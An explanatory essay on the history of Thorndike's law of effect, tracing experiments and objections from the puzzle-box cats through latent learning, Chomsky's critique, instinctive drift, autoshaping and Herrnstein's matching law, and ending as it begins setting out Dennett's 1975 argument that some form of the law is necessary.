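# Can the law of effect be dispensed with in explaining behaviour? Dennett's 1975 argument and the debate around it

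## What the law of effect says

According to the law of effect, an action followed by a reward becomes more likely to recur in the same situation. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting when its owner raises a hand will sit more often when the hand goes up. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1874–1949) drew the principle from experiments with cats in the 1890s. It later became central to behaviourism, the school that set out to explain behaviour by an animal's surroundings and training, without appeal to its thoughts. Since the 1920s psychologists have argued over whether the law explains all learning, some of it or none. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1975) took the unusual position that behaviourism fails but that no adequate explanation of behaviour can do without some version of the law.

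### Thorndike's cats

Thorndike published his experiments as a monograph in June 1898. According to Clark (2019), he wanted to find the origins of human mental faculties by studying mental life in other animals. The evidence available at the time was mostly anecdotal. George Romanes, a British naturalist, had collected reports of cats that opened doors by jumping up and pressing the thumb latch, and he credited them with reasoning about how doors work. In *Animal Intelligence*, which reprints the monograph, Thorndike (1911) complained that such stories come from a biased sample, because people report the cats that open doors but not the thousands that sit yowling behind them.

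Thorndike built boxes, most of them about twenty inches long and twelve high, with a door that a weight pulled open as soon as the animal released a bolt. In box A the cat had to claw or bite a wire loop near the front. Box C had a wooden button to turn, box G had a thumb latch that worked only if the cat also pushed the door outward, and box K required three separate acts. Thorndike repeatedly put a very hungry cat inside, left food in sight outside, and timed the escape. If a cat had not escaped after ten or fifteen minutes, he took it out without feeding it. He used twelve cats, eleven of them under a year old.

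A young cat in its first box squeezed at the gaps, bit the bars and clawed at everything within reach, sometimes for eight or ten minutes, until a paw happened to catch the loop. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial in box A. Its next five trials took 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds, and the last eight of its 24 trials each took between 5 and 10 seconds. Thorndike explained that the pleasure of success had "stamped in" the one impulse that worked, while the useless ones gradually died out.

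He also took the curves as evidence against insight. If a cat had worked out what the loop was for, he argued, its times should have dropped at once to a few seconds and stayed there, but he found no such drop in the complex tasks. He based a second argument on the thumb latch in box G. All eight cats he tried there pressed the latch while scrambling, five got out, and only three learned to use it. Two of the others escaped several times and then failed again, which is hard to explain if they had understood the latch.

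The argument works against Romanes, since it shows that a cat can learn to open a latch without reasoning. It is weaker as proof that cats cannot reason. Some of the easier boxes did produce abrupt drops in escape time, but Thorndike held that the act in these boxes was simple enough for a single success to stamp it in. A sudden drop would therefore have counted as evidence of insight only in a hard box. Some boxes also gave the cat nothing to understand. In one version, the string ran outside, where the cat could not see it. In box Z, Thorndike opened the way out whenever the cat licked itself, which a human prisoner would also have had to discover by accident. The cats learned this, but then licked less and less until only a turn of the head remained, and Thorndike admitted he did not know why. He was fairly careful about scope, at least in places. He thought his conclusions probably held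 for other mammals, but he left out the primates.

### The two laws and their revision

According to Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, the name "law of effect" first appeared in print in 1905, after Thorndike's experiments with cats. Thorndike gave the law its classic wording in 1911. Under that wording, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, a response that satisfaction accompanies or closely follows becomes, other things being equal, more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when the situation returns. Discomfort weakens the connection. More satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

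Thorndike spelled out what the "other things" were. One was delay. He thought that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button if the door opened one second later, but would almost certainly never learn to if the door took five hundred seconds to open. Another was attention. A cat that nudges the button with its nose while busy clawing somewhere else learns less from the door opening. Some responses also connect with some situations more readily than others do. He defined "satisfaction" by the animal's behaviour: a satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep.

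Hearst stresses that, on Thorndike's theory, the reward is not part of what the animal learns. The cat learns only a bond between the sight of the box and the movement of the paw. The fish strengthens this bond, but the cat does not come to expect fish.

Thorndike paired the law of effect with a law of exercise, which held that merely repeating a response in a situation strengthens the bond between the two. Around 1930 he went back to experiments on learning and concluded "I was wrong" about both exercise and punishment. To test exercise, he had blindfolded people try to draw a four-inch line many hundreds of times without telling them how they were doing. If repetition alone built habits, the lengths a person drew most often at the start should have become increasingly dominant, but they did not. People improved when he told them the length of each line.

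Thorndike tested the effect of punishment on chicks. Each chick chose among three alleys, one leading to a minute of food and company and the other two to thirty seconds shut up alone. Reward made a choice more frequent, but confinement seemed to have little or no effect. Thorndike found the same pattern in people learning lists of words, who tended to repeat an answer after hearing "right", while hearing "wrong" did not make them drop one. He therefore withdrew the half of the law that concerned discomfort.

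Thorndike probably gave up more of the law than his data required. His son Robert, who ran many of the chick trials, recalled that a chick was often reluctant to enter any alley just after punishment, and Thorndike left those refusals out of the count. The punishment, half a minute alone, was also mild compared with the reward of a minute with food and company. In the word experiments, "wrong" gave less information than "right". If the answer is a number from one to ten, "wrong" rules out only one of them. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the next generation, at first reached a conclusion like Thorndike's, but later admitted that severe enough punishment can weaken behaviour quite effectively. The half of the law about reward survived all this without trouble, and from here on "law of effect" means that half.

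### Hull and Skinner

Thorndike's law leaves open what makes a reward rewarding. Clark Hull, who worked at Yale and built the most elaborate behaviourist theory of the 1940s, proposed that a response grows stronger when a reduction in some bodily need, such as hunger or thirst, closely follows it. Dennett quotes Hull's view that a primary task of psychology is to understand why behaviour is so generally adaptive, by which Hull meant that it reduces needs and helps the animal to survive. On Hull's theory, an experimenter who keeps a rat from water can predict, before any training, that water will work as a reward. But his followers also face a problem that Thorndike had avoided. Thorndike had noticed that excitement, overeating and alcohol are powerful satisfiers for human beings, and a follower of Hull has to find a need that each of them reduces.

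Skinner defined reinforcers without reference to satisfaction or need. For him a reinforcer is any event that makes the behaviour it follows more likely to recur, and one finds out which events are reinforcers by trying them. This definition led to a dispute over whether the law is circular. Skinner insisted that the law "is no theory" and merely specifies a procedure for changing the probability of a response (*Cumulative Record*, quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022).

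The procedure is operant conditioning, also called instrumental learning, in which behaviour changes because of its consequences. It differs from classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, and in which the learner finds out that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dog hears a bell before it gets food, and after a while it salivates at the bell. The food comes whether or not the dog salivates, whereas a rat that presses a lever for food gets none without pressing. Skinner used that difference in 1938 to set his own subject apart, and remarked that the process was very probably the one Thorndike had studied. A year later he wrote to Thorndike that he had been "merely carrying on your puzzle box experiments".

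Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, proposed measuring how often an animal repeats a small response, such as a peck or a press, when it is free to do so at any time. Thorndike's measure, escape time, depends on many things besides learning, including what the animal is doing when the clock starts. The response rate rises as the animal learns and falls when the reinforcer stops coming. Pigeons could keep up four or five thousand pecks an hour for fifteen hours. Skinner also described a simpler demonstration for the classroom. The teacher brings a pigeon down to 80 per cent of its normal weight, watches its head against a scale on the far wall, and presents food each time the head rises above a chosen mark. The teacher then raises the mark, and within minutes the bird is walking about with its head as high as it will go. The trainer builds the act in steps by rewarding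 whatever comes closest to it, whereas Thorndike's cats had to stumble on the whole successful act.

### The law as a formula

Once learning means a change in the probability of a response, one can write the law down. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller began to publish mathematical models of this sort in 1951. In the simplest, p is the probability that the animal performs the action in a given situation, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. After a reward,

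p becomes p + a(1 − p).

Each reward raises p by the same fraction, a, of the remaining gap, 1 − p. If an action starts with p = 0.1 and a = 0.2, one reward raises p to 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28, and a second raises it to 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.424. After ten rewards, p is about 0.90.

To apply this to the puzzle box, suppose that the cat makes one movement at a time and that each has probability p of being the right one. It then needs 1/p movements on average to get out, which is ten on the first trial, 3.6 on the second and 2.4 on the third. The times fall steeply and then level off, with plenty of scatter because the right movement comes by chance, roughly as in cat 12's record. Since the probabilities of all the movements must add up to one, the combined probability of the wrong ones falls from 0.9 to 0.72 to 0.576 without any punishment, so the reward half of the law alone can make useless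 clawing fade away.

This formula is only one version of the law of effect. In *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning*, Wechsler, Shearer and Erk (2025) use another version, which biologists and economists have used since the 1980s and 1990s. Each action has a running total of the payoffs it has brought, and its probability is that total divided by the sum of all the totals. If the right action starts at 1 and the rest together at 9, p is again 0.1. If each reward then adds 1 to the right action's total, the first reward raises p to 2/11, or 0.18, the second to 3/12, or 0.25, and ten rewards raise it only to 11/20, or 0.55. Nearly all of these numbers differ from those the first formula gives. As the totals grow, each new reward changes p less, which fits the common finding that practice helps a great deal early on and little later.

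### Beliefs, desires and three separate claims

Neither formula mentions what the animal believes or wants, whereas everyday explanations of behaviour usually do. We might say that Anna took an umbrella this morning because she believed that it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this an intentional explanation, meaning one that explains behaviour by what the agent believes, wants, expects or intends. ("Intentional" here does not mean "on purpose".) To explain the same act by the law of effect, we would say that Anna stayed dry when she picked up umbrellas under dark skies in the past, and so dark skies now make her likely to pick one up.

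Skinner objected that explaining an animal's act by saying it expects food only replaces the task of explaining the act with the task of explaining the expectation, which is no easier. Dennett grants part of this. He points out that economists and political scientists routinely use intentional explanations (voters chose the Democrat because they believed the Republican to be anti-labour) and leave it to psychologists to explain how there come to be creatures rational enough for such explanations to work. It does not follow that a history of reinforcement can replace beliefs and desires, a separate question that Dennett addressed in another essay, "Skinner Skinned" (1978).

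People in this debate often confuse three claims about the law. The most modest is that the law is a true generalisation about some learning. Experiments with cats in boxes and pigeons in cages support this claim, and few people on any side deny it.

The sufficiency claim is that the law of effect explains all learning. Thorndike came very close to it in 1911, when he wrote that "the laws of exercise and effect account for all learning", including imitation and reasoning. His longest example was a child learning to talk. He suggested that the child babbles and parents reward whatever comes nearest to the word. This would explain why two-syllable words are so much harder than one-syllable ones. If the child has thirty sounds to draw on, the chance of hitting the best match is one in thirty for one syllable and one in nine hundred for two. He knew the objection that children sometimes repeat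 words they have never practised, and replied only that nobody had yet recorded a child's speech fully enough to show it. When he gave up most of the law of exercise twenty years later, the law of effect had to explain nearly all learning by itself.

The necessity claim is that any full explanation of intelligent behaviour must use some form of the law. It neither implies the sufficiency claim nor follows from it. Flour is necessary for bread but will not make a loaf without water, and a theory that explained all learning might still have a rival that explained it equally well by other means. One clear case of an animal learning without reward would refute the sufficiency claim but not the necessity claim, since a complete account of that animal's intelligence might still need the law elsewhere.

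Dennett rejects the sufficiency claim in its behaviourist form. In his view, Hull, Skinner and their followers produced only "ever more sophisticated failures" when they tried to make the law cover all of learning, though it may well cover much of it. He defends the necessity claim, and thinks we can know it without experiments, from what an explanation of intelligence has to achieve. The claim does not require that every intelligent act result from reward, or that selection happen in outward behaviour. Its strength therefore depends on how much "some form of the law" can differ from Thorndike's principle and still count as a version of it.

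## Experiments and arguments against the law, 1929 to 1974

The first attacks on the law of effect targeted the sufficiency claim. In 1932 Edward Tolman and two colleagues published a paper whose title began "A disproof of the law of effect". Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, held that rats learn facts about their surroundings. Few of his opponents accepted that the paper disproved the law. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, described the problem of reinforcement as still the subject of heated controversy, almost forty years after Thorndike had made the law a formal doctrine. By the early 1970s the critics had much more evidence, and many psychologists had concluded that they could drop the law.

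### Learning without reward

Tolman's best evidence came from a design that Hugh Blodgett, also at Berkeley, introduced in 1929. Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end from the first day. Another group found food there only from the third day, and another only from the seventh. Until then, the rats in these two groups ate later, in their home cages. They hardly improved while the maze held no food, but their errors fell steeply the day after they first found it.

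Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze of fourteen T-shaped units, and added a group that never found food. A second group found food every day, and a third found it only from day 11. On day 11 the late-fed rats still made roughly seven wrong turns a run, about as many as the rats that never found food, but on day 12 they made roughly three. They caught up with the rats fed from the start and then did slightly better (Ormrod, 2008). Tolman called this latent learning and concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to show it until there was food to reach.

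The result is hard for Thorndike to explain because one reward seems to have had too large an effect. The run on day 11 included about seven wrong turns, and if food strengthened whatever the rat had just done, it should have strengthened those mistakes as well as the right turns. Thorndike could reply that food most strengthens the turns closest to it, but a rat cannot halve its errors in a fourteen-unit maze by improving only the last turn or two.

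Defenders of the law replied that the unfed rats had been getting rewards of a kind. The error counts give them some support, since, as Ormrod notes, both unfed groups improved a little before any food appeared. Getting out of the maze may have been a mild reward. *Tell me why*, a recent paper on episodic memory, still gives this explanation for the slight improvement of the rats that never found food. Exploring may also have been rewarding in itself, and running into a dead end mildly unpleasant. Hull eventually revised his theory to fit the results, proposing that a small reward is enough to build a habit, while the size of the reward determines how vigorously the animal performs it. On this account, the unfed rats had been building the right habits on small rewards, and the food made them use those habits.

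This reply works, but anyone who makes it concedes most of what Tolman wanted. It separates what an animal has learned from what it does, and holds that food mainly affects what the animal does. It also makes the sufficiency claim very hard to test, because if a change of scene or a lift out of the maze counts as a reinforcer, no experimenter can run a rat through a maze without supplying one.

The experiments do not settle the matter in Tolman's favour either. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found authors still claiming that latent learning had proved reinforcement unnecessary and that behaviourists could not explain it. He objected to both claims, and to the common statement that Skinner thought reinforcement necessary for learning. Some experiments also went against Tolman. In 1946 Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt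 trained thirsty rats in a Y-shaped maze with water on one side and food on the other. When the same rats were hungry rather than thirsty, they kept running to the water side, as though they had learned nothing about the food they had passed every day.

The details of the unrewarded runs also matter. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, a 2026 computational paper, takes up an old study by Karn and Munn, who gave groups of rats different kinds of experience in a maze before adding food. How fast the rats later learned depended on the kind of experience they had been given. In one group, each unrewarded trial ended when the rat reached the place where the food would later be. A follower of Hull would say that ending the trial there rewarded the rat for reaching it.

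Tolman's explanation was that rats form a "cognitive map", an internal picture of where things are. In 1946 he and two colleagues tested this by training 56 rats to reach food along a winding path, then blocking the path and opening a fan of new ones. Just over a third of the rats took the path that led most directly to where the food had been, far more than took any other. But the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so the rats may simply have headed towards it. A meta-analysis from 2026, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found that the result replicates poorly and gives little evidence of short cuts. The evidence for latent learning is stronger. It counts against the idea that reward is what connects a situation with a movement, but it doesn't particularly support the idea of maps.

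### Is the law true by definition?

The defenders' freedom to find rewards in an empty maze raises a more general worry that the law is circular. Suppose a psychologist says that a rat presses a lever more often because pressing produced a reinforcer, a food pellet. If her only evidence that the pellet was a reinforcer is that the rat pressed more often, she is using the increase in pressing to explain itself. If reinforcers are identified only in this way, no experiment could refute the law, because whenever a reward failed to strengthen an action, she would conclude that it had not been a reinforcer.

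Postman thought circularity was the law's most serious difficulty. Thorndike had defined a satisfying state as one the animal acts to reach or keep, and Postman imagined a critic rewording this to say that the animal does what it does because it does it. He admitted that the parody was not quite fair, but he complained that psychologists could usually find out whether something was satisfying only in a learning experiment, and so could not then cite it as the cause of the learning. Hull's version avoids this problem because an experimenter can measure a need in advance. But it seems to be false, since rats work for saccharin, which doesn't nourish them, and monkeys work for a look through a window.

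Paul Meehl, a psychologist at Minnesota, gave the best-known answer in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950). He accepted that experimenters find out what is reinforcing by trying it. This defines a reinforcer, which is harmless as long as nobody mistakes the definition for a discovery. But once experimenters have found that a pellet strengthens lever-pressing, they can predict that it will also strengthen pulling a chain or turning right in a maze. This is an empirical claim because the prediction could fail. Meehl called a reinforcer "trans-situational" if it strengthens any response the animal is able to learn. His weak law of effect states that all reinforcers are trans-situational. His strong law adds that whenever learning strengthens a response, it involves a trans-situational reinforcer.

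Latent learning is evidence against the strong law, which is close to the sufficiency claim, but not against the weak law, since a rat might learn its way around without food and still learn other things because of food.

Meehl's answer removes the circularity, but it cannot predict whether a new event will reinforce behaviour the first time it is tested. An experimenter has to discover by trial that a rat will work for saccharin before predicting anything else about saccharin. Skinner was content with this. In *Science and Human Behavior* he remarked that people can often guess what will reinforce somebody else, but only because they have made a rough survey of what reinforces them. The guess is good only to the extent that the other creature resembles them. Some later defenders thought the worry about circularity was misplaced, arguing that the same objection could be raised against any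 explanation by a general law.

The weak law also turned out to be false as it stands. David Premack proposed that psychologists should stop looking for a property that all reinforcers share and instead rank an animal's activities by how much of each it does when free to do as it likes. Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, predicted that the chance to engage in a higher-ranked activity would reinforce a lower-ranked one. He tested this on schoolchildren with a pinball machine and a machine that dispensed sweets. Some children mostly played and others mostly ate. The eaters played more when playing got them sweets, and the players ate more when eating gave them access to the pinball machine.

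An activity in the middle of the ranking therefore reinforces the activities below it but not those above it. Premack concluded that anyone who asks whether something is a reinforcer must also ask "With respect to what Rs?", where an R is a response. In later tests with monkeys he found the pattern he expected, though the evidence came mainly from one animal. He also reversed the usual arrangement with rats. A thirsty rat will run in order to drink, but rats with plenty of water and little exercise drank more when drinking released the running wheel.

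Premack's rule answers Postman's complaint because the experimenter measures the ranking before training begins, so the prediction can be refuted, even for an activity that nobody has used as a reward before. Experiments soon refuted it. In *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement*, Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967) found that a more probable activity reinforced a less probable one only if the arrangement kept the more probable one below its normal level, and that a less probable activity could also reinforce a more probable one.

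In 1974 William Timberlake and James Allison turned this finding into a general rule, which they called response deprivation. Call the activity that the animal must perform the instrumental one, and the activity it earns the contingent one. Reinforcement occurs when an animal that does its usual amount of the instrumental activity would get less than its usual amount of the contingent one. If the schedule demands I units of the first for every C units of the second, and the free amounts are O₁ and O₂, the condition is

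I/C > O₁/O₂.

A child left to herself for an hour might read for 10 minutes and play for 40. On Premack's rule, play will always reinforce reading and reading will never reinforce play. But if each minute of reading earns four minutes of play, her usual 10 minutes of reading already earn her usual 40 of play, so she has no need to read more. If each minute of reading earns only two minutes of play, her usual reading earns half the play she wants, and she should read more. Reading could also reinforce play. If she must play for eight minutes to earn one minute of reading, her usual 40 minutes of play earn only five of reading, and she should play more. Timberlake and Wozny (1979) made the same reversal with rats that could run or eat. By changing how much of one activity was required to earn the other, they could deprive a rat of either activity and so make either one the reinforcer.

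Response deprivation avoids the charge of circularity most fully, because it predicts which activity will increase from two measurements made before training and one ratio that the experimenter sets. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), who review the work from Meehl onwards, present it as the outcome of a long effort to specify reinforcers in advance. But it keeps very little of Thorndike's account. Food is no longer a reinforcer in itself, and even eating does not always reinforce running, because a change of schedule can reverse which activity reinforces the other. The animal behaves as though it were defending its normal pattern of activity against interference, which is more like a household adjusting its spending than a bond growing stronger. The rule also does not explain the baseline, such as why this child likes to play for forty minutes.

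None of this helps a psychologist who identifies a reinforcer after the fact without measuring anything, a practice Dennett complained about in 1975. The charge of circularity was fair against many of the explanations behaviourists gave, even though the law itself can be stated without circularity.

### Chomsky's review of Skinner

The linguist Noam Chomsky made this kind of complaint about Skinner's account of language. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner had tried to explain speech in the terms he had used for rats and pigeons. A remark was a response, something in the speaker's surroundings was its stimulus, and a history of reinforcement connected the two. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Chomsky argued that these terms have a clear meaning in the laboratory but lose it outside.

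Chomsky began with stimuli. In Skinner's box the stimulus is a light that the experimenter switches on. In front of a painting, a viewer might say "Dutch", and Skinner would explain that subtle properties of the picture controlled the response. But the viewer might instead have said that the picture clashed with the wallpaper, hung too low, or reminded her of last summer's camping trip. For each remark one can find a property of the picture or the room to serve as the stimulus, but only after hearing the remark. Chomsky added that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", though neither the man nor the city had ever been a stimulus for him.

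Chomsky made the same criticism of "reinforcement". In Skinner's examples, a writer may be reinforced by the effect of his books on readers he will never meet, and people who talk to themselves are reinforced by their own talking. A reinforcer that need never reach the person whose behaviour it strengthens has little in common with a food pellet. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become a less exact way of saying that X wants or likes Y.

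Chomsky also argued that people cannot be repeating responses that brought a reward before, because nearly every sentence they utter is new to them. Children of immigrants pick up a second language from other children in the street, while their parents, who have far more to gain from speaking it well, struggle for years. Nobody shapes the children's grammar with careful rewards. Chomsky thought that children must be born with the ability to work out the rules of a grammar from what they hear, though in 1959 he could say little about how they do it. On this view, Thorndike's babbling child might learn some pronunciation from her parents' rewards, but not how to build a sentence that nobody has said to her.

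Behaviourists were slow to answer. In a preface to the 1967 reprint of his review, Chomsky wrote that he would change little of substance and knew of no attempt to meet his criticisms. Kenneth MacCorquodale published a rebuttal in 1970. He argued that Chomsky had attacked a mixture of behaviourist doctrines, including Hull's theory that reinforcement reduces a need, which Skinner did not hold. He also read Skinner's book as offering the hypothesis that the laws of the laboratory extend to speech, and argued that a lack of experiments does not refute it. Palmer (2006), in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, goes further and accuses Chomsky of never acknowledging the review's errors or its aggressive tone.

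MacCorquodale was right that Chomsky conflated views held by different people, but the point about painting and wallpaper does not depend on that confusion. It repeats Postman's complaint, which is stronger here because Meehl's remedy requires a further test and Skinner's book offers hardly any. The review undermined Skinner's claim to have explained speech. It did not challenge the findings on pigeons or settle whether reward plays some smaller part in learning to talk.

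### Limits in animals

A more surprising problem for the law came from animals trained by two of Skinner's former students, Keller and Marian Breland. The Brelands ran a business in Arkansas that used operant conditioning to train animals for shows and advertisements, and they had trained over 6,000 animals of 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, a title that parodies Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) described what had gone wrong in the training.

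The Brelands tried to train one raccoon to pick up coins and drop them in a metal box for food. It easily learned to pick up a single coin, but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and held on to it for several seconds before dropping it. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The habit grew worse with time, and the Brelands gave up. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" and did so eagerly for weeks. Then they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to carry four coins six feet. The Brelands suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough and cut their food, but the rooting increased.

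Rubbing and rooting delayed the food and had not been rewarded more promptly than plain carrying, so by the law of effect they should have died out. The Brelands noticed that raccoons rub and wash their food in the wild and that pigs root for theirs. They used the term "instinctive drift" for the tendency of trained behaviour to shift towards whatever the species naturally does to get that kind of food. Marian Breland Bailey later recalled, in an interview that CattleDog Publishing released alongside the original paper, that biologists and many psychologists were delighted with the paper. Strict behaviourists accused the couple of desertion, and Skinner at first saw it that way too.

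In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) found that rats connect some signals more readily with illness and others more readily with pain. Many theorists had supposed that any signal an animal can notice will connect equally well with any consequence. The rats drank sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. The experimenters then made some rats ill with X-rays or a drug, and gave others an electric shock. Afterwards they tested the rats with sweet water alone and with plain water accompanied by the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but readily drank the "bright, noisy water". The shocked rats did the reverse.

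All the rats had met both signals together, so neither timing nor how noticeable the signals were can explain the difference. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper and one consultant complained that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a reinforcer. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with the size and flavour of food pellets as the two signals, and got the same pattern. Later work showed that rats learn to avoid a taste even if the illness begins hours after they eat. Thorndike had thought his cats could learn only when the delay was far shorter.

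The experiment bears on the law only indirectly, because it concerns learning to avoid something, and much of that learning looks like classical conditioning. Thorndike had also made some allowance for connections that form more readily than others. Still, if the connections an animal can form depend on its species and on the kind of consequence, Meehl's trans-situational reinforcer faces a further problem, because an experimenter cannot assume that an event that works in one case will work in the next.

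Experiments on pigeons conflicted most directly with the law. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a disc, called a key, for a few seconds and then gave the pigeon grain, whatever it had done. The pigeons began to peck the key, although pecking gained them nothing. In 1969 David Williams and Harriet Williams changed the arrangement so that a peck switched off the light and cancelled the grain. The pigeons could now get all their food by leaving the key alone, but they kept pecking, and some lost much of their food as a result.

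Barry Schwartz and David Williams tested whether pigeons kept pecking a key because they had not noticed that pecking cancelled their food. They gave each bird two kinds of trial. In one, pecking a red key cancelled the food. In the other, a white key brought food just as often, whether or not the bird pecked it. *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* reports that the birds were sensitive to the cancelling of food, but not enough to stop pecking. In a companion study, *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), Schwartz and Williams timed the pecks. Reward affected how often the birds made longer pecks, but not how often they made very short ones. They suggested that the short pecks come from the bird's ordinary way of feeding, and that food triggers them directly.

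This is a plausible account of the whole puzzle. Whenever the bird doesn't peck the lit key, grain follows, so the light remains a signal for grain, and pigeons peck at such signals. Other experimenters have found comparable behaviour in rats, rabbits, quail and dogs. Richard Herrnstein of Harvard, who had studied with Skinner, and a colleague tried to save an explanation by reward, proposing that the lit key had itself become a reinforcer because it had so often come before food. That is possible, but a peck switches the light off, so the bird would be removing the supposed reinforcer by pecking.

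Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated an experiment in which Skinner had fed pigeons at regular intervals whatever they did. Skinner had reported that each bird developed its own ritual, such as turning in circles, and explained that the food had accidentally strengthened whatever the bird was doing when it arrived. Staddon and Simmelhag watched more closely and found that nearly all their birds ended up pecking as the food became due. In several birds, pecking replaced an earlier habit that had been happening just when the food came, although on Skinner's explanation the food should have strengthened that habit and kept it going.

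They kept the law but compared it with evolution by natural selection, in which one process produces variation and another eliminates most of it. On their account, reward does the eliminating, and a second set of principles is needed to explain which behaviour appears in a situation in the first place. The raccoon's rubbing and the pigeon's short pecks would be explained by this second set. The animal evidence fits this division fairly well. The Brelands' pigs learned to carry coins for food, so reward was effective on them for weeks, but it could not keep the carrying from giving way to something the pigs did anyway around food.

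### The matching law

While these objections accumulated, Herrnstein was turning the law into something more exact than Thorndike or Hull had managed. He gave pigeons two keys. Each had its own timer, which made food available at irregular intervals, and the next peck on that key collected it. Since food might be waiting on either side, it paid a bird to try both. In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), Herrnstein reported how the birds divided their pecks when he changed the average intervals. With one key paying about every 1.8 minutes and the other about every 9, the first delivers some 33 of the 40 rewards available in an hour, or 83 per cent. The birds gave it close to the same share of their pecks. In symbols,

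B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the rates of pecking on the two keys and R₁ and R₂ the rates of reward. This is the matching law.

Herrnstein (1970), in *On the law of effect*, extended it to a single key. A pigeon with one key still has a choice, because it can preen, look about or walk around, and these activities bring small rewards of their own. Write B for the rate of pecking and R for the rewards that pecking earns. Write Bₑ for everything else the bird does and Rₑ for the rewards that come from it. Matching then gives B/(B + Bₑ) = R/(R + Rₑ). If the total amount of behaviour, B + Bₑ, is a constant k, this becomes

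B = kR/(R + Rₑ).

Suppose k is 100 pecks a minute and the bird gets 20 rewards an hour from everything other than pecking. If pecking also earns 20 rewards an hour, B is 100 × 20/40, or 50 pecks a minute. Tripling the rewards for pecking to 60 gives 100 × 60/80, or 75. Tripling them again to 180 gives 90. Each increase in rewards raises the pecking rate by less than the one before, and the rate never reaches 100.

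Behaviour depends on the surroundings as well as the reward. If R stays at 20 but the background rises to 60, the rate falls from 50 to 25, although pecking brings the same reward as before. If the background drops to 5, the rate rises to 80. McDowell (1982), who explained the equation to therapists, calls the first environment rich and the second barren. A therapist can therefore try to weaken an unwanted habit by making other things in a patient's life more rewarding, without punishing the habit or removing what keeps it going. Thorndike's wording doesn't suggest this, since it leaves out the rewards available elsewhere.

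The equation fits many experiments, though partly because the experimenter estimates two of its numbers, k and Rₑ, from the same data. Later comparisons showed that raising the rewards from about 10 to about 100 an hour seldom doubled a pigeon's rate of response but often raised a rat's more than sixfold. The equation can accommodate both results if Rₑ, the rate of background rewards, differs between the species. An exact doubling requires 12.5 background rewards an hour, and a sixfold rise requires 125. Nobody can count these rewards directly, so it is uncertain whether rats in bare experimental boxes really receive ten times as many as pigeons. There is stronger evidence against the assumption that k is constant. It should stay the same when the experimenter makes each reward larger, but in a number of experiments it changed. Supporters now use a modified form of the equation with an added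 exponent.

The matching law does not answer Postman either. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan observe that it predicts relative performance once the reinforcer is known, but gives no way to identify a reinforcer beforehand. It also describes only steady behaviour, after the bird has settled, and several quite different processes could produce that behaviour. Gallistel, in *Deconstructing law of effect*, doubts that the law of effect is one of them. He and three collaborators changed the rates of reward while rats were dividing their time between two places, and the rats adjusted about as quickly as anyone could have detected the change, which is faster than gradual strengthening should allow. Gallistel proposes instead that the rat keeps track of how much each place yields and divides its time by a fixed policy that training did not create. On this account, rewards change what the rat takes the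 world to be like without changing how it chooses.

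## Dennett's argument of 1975, step by step

The experiments against the sufficiency claim matter little to Dennett's case for the necessity claim. *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* has only a few lines on latent learning and reports no new experiments. Dennett reprinted the paper in his 1978 essay collection *Brainstorms*, together with a later essay on artificial intelligence that fills in some steps in the 1975 argument.

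### The ban on begging the question

Dennett observed that economists leave it to psychologists to explain how there come to be rational creatures. Psychologists cannot answer that people act sensibly because something sensible inside them is in charge, since they would then have to explain that thing too.

An account of intelligence is question-begging, in this sense, if it assumes an intelligent part or maker and doesn't explain it. It might credit the good sense of animals to an intelligent Creator, or put a homunculus (Latin for "little man") in control of the nervous system. A theory contains a homunculus, in effect, whenever it gives some part of the mind a task that itself needs intelligence. Suppose a theory of memory includes a component that fetches whichever memories are relevant to the current situation. Working out what is relevant is a large part of being intelligent, so the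 theory has only moved the problem to that component.

Dennett takes Darwin's theory of natural selection as his model of an explanation that avoids this. Variations arise without regard to what an animal needs, and those that happen to help it survive become more common. The law of effect has the same form, as Staddon and Simmelhag had already noticed. Dennett treats pairs of stimulus and response, such as the sight of the puzzle box and a pull on the loop, as a population. The pairs are put together more or less arbitrarily, and reinforcers select among them. A pair that brings no reward goes extinct by failing to reproduce. Nothing kills it, since each response lasts only a moment anyway.

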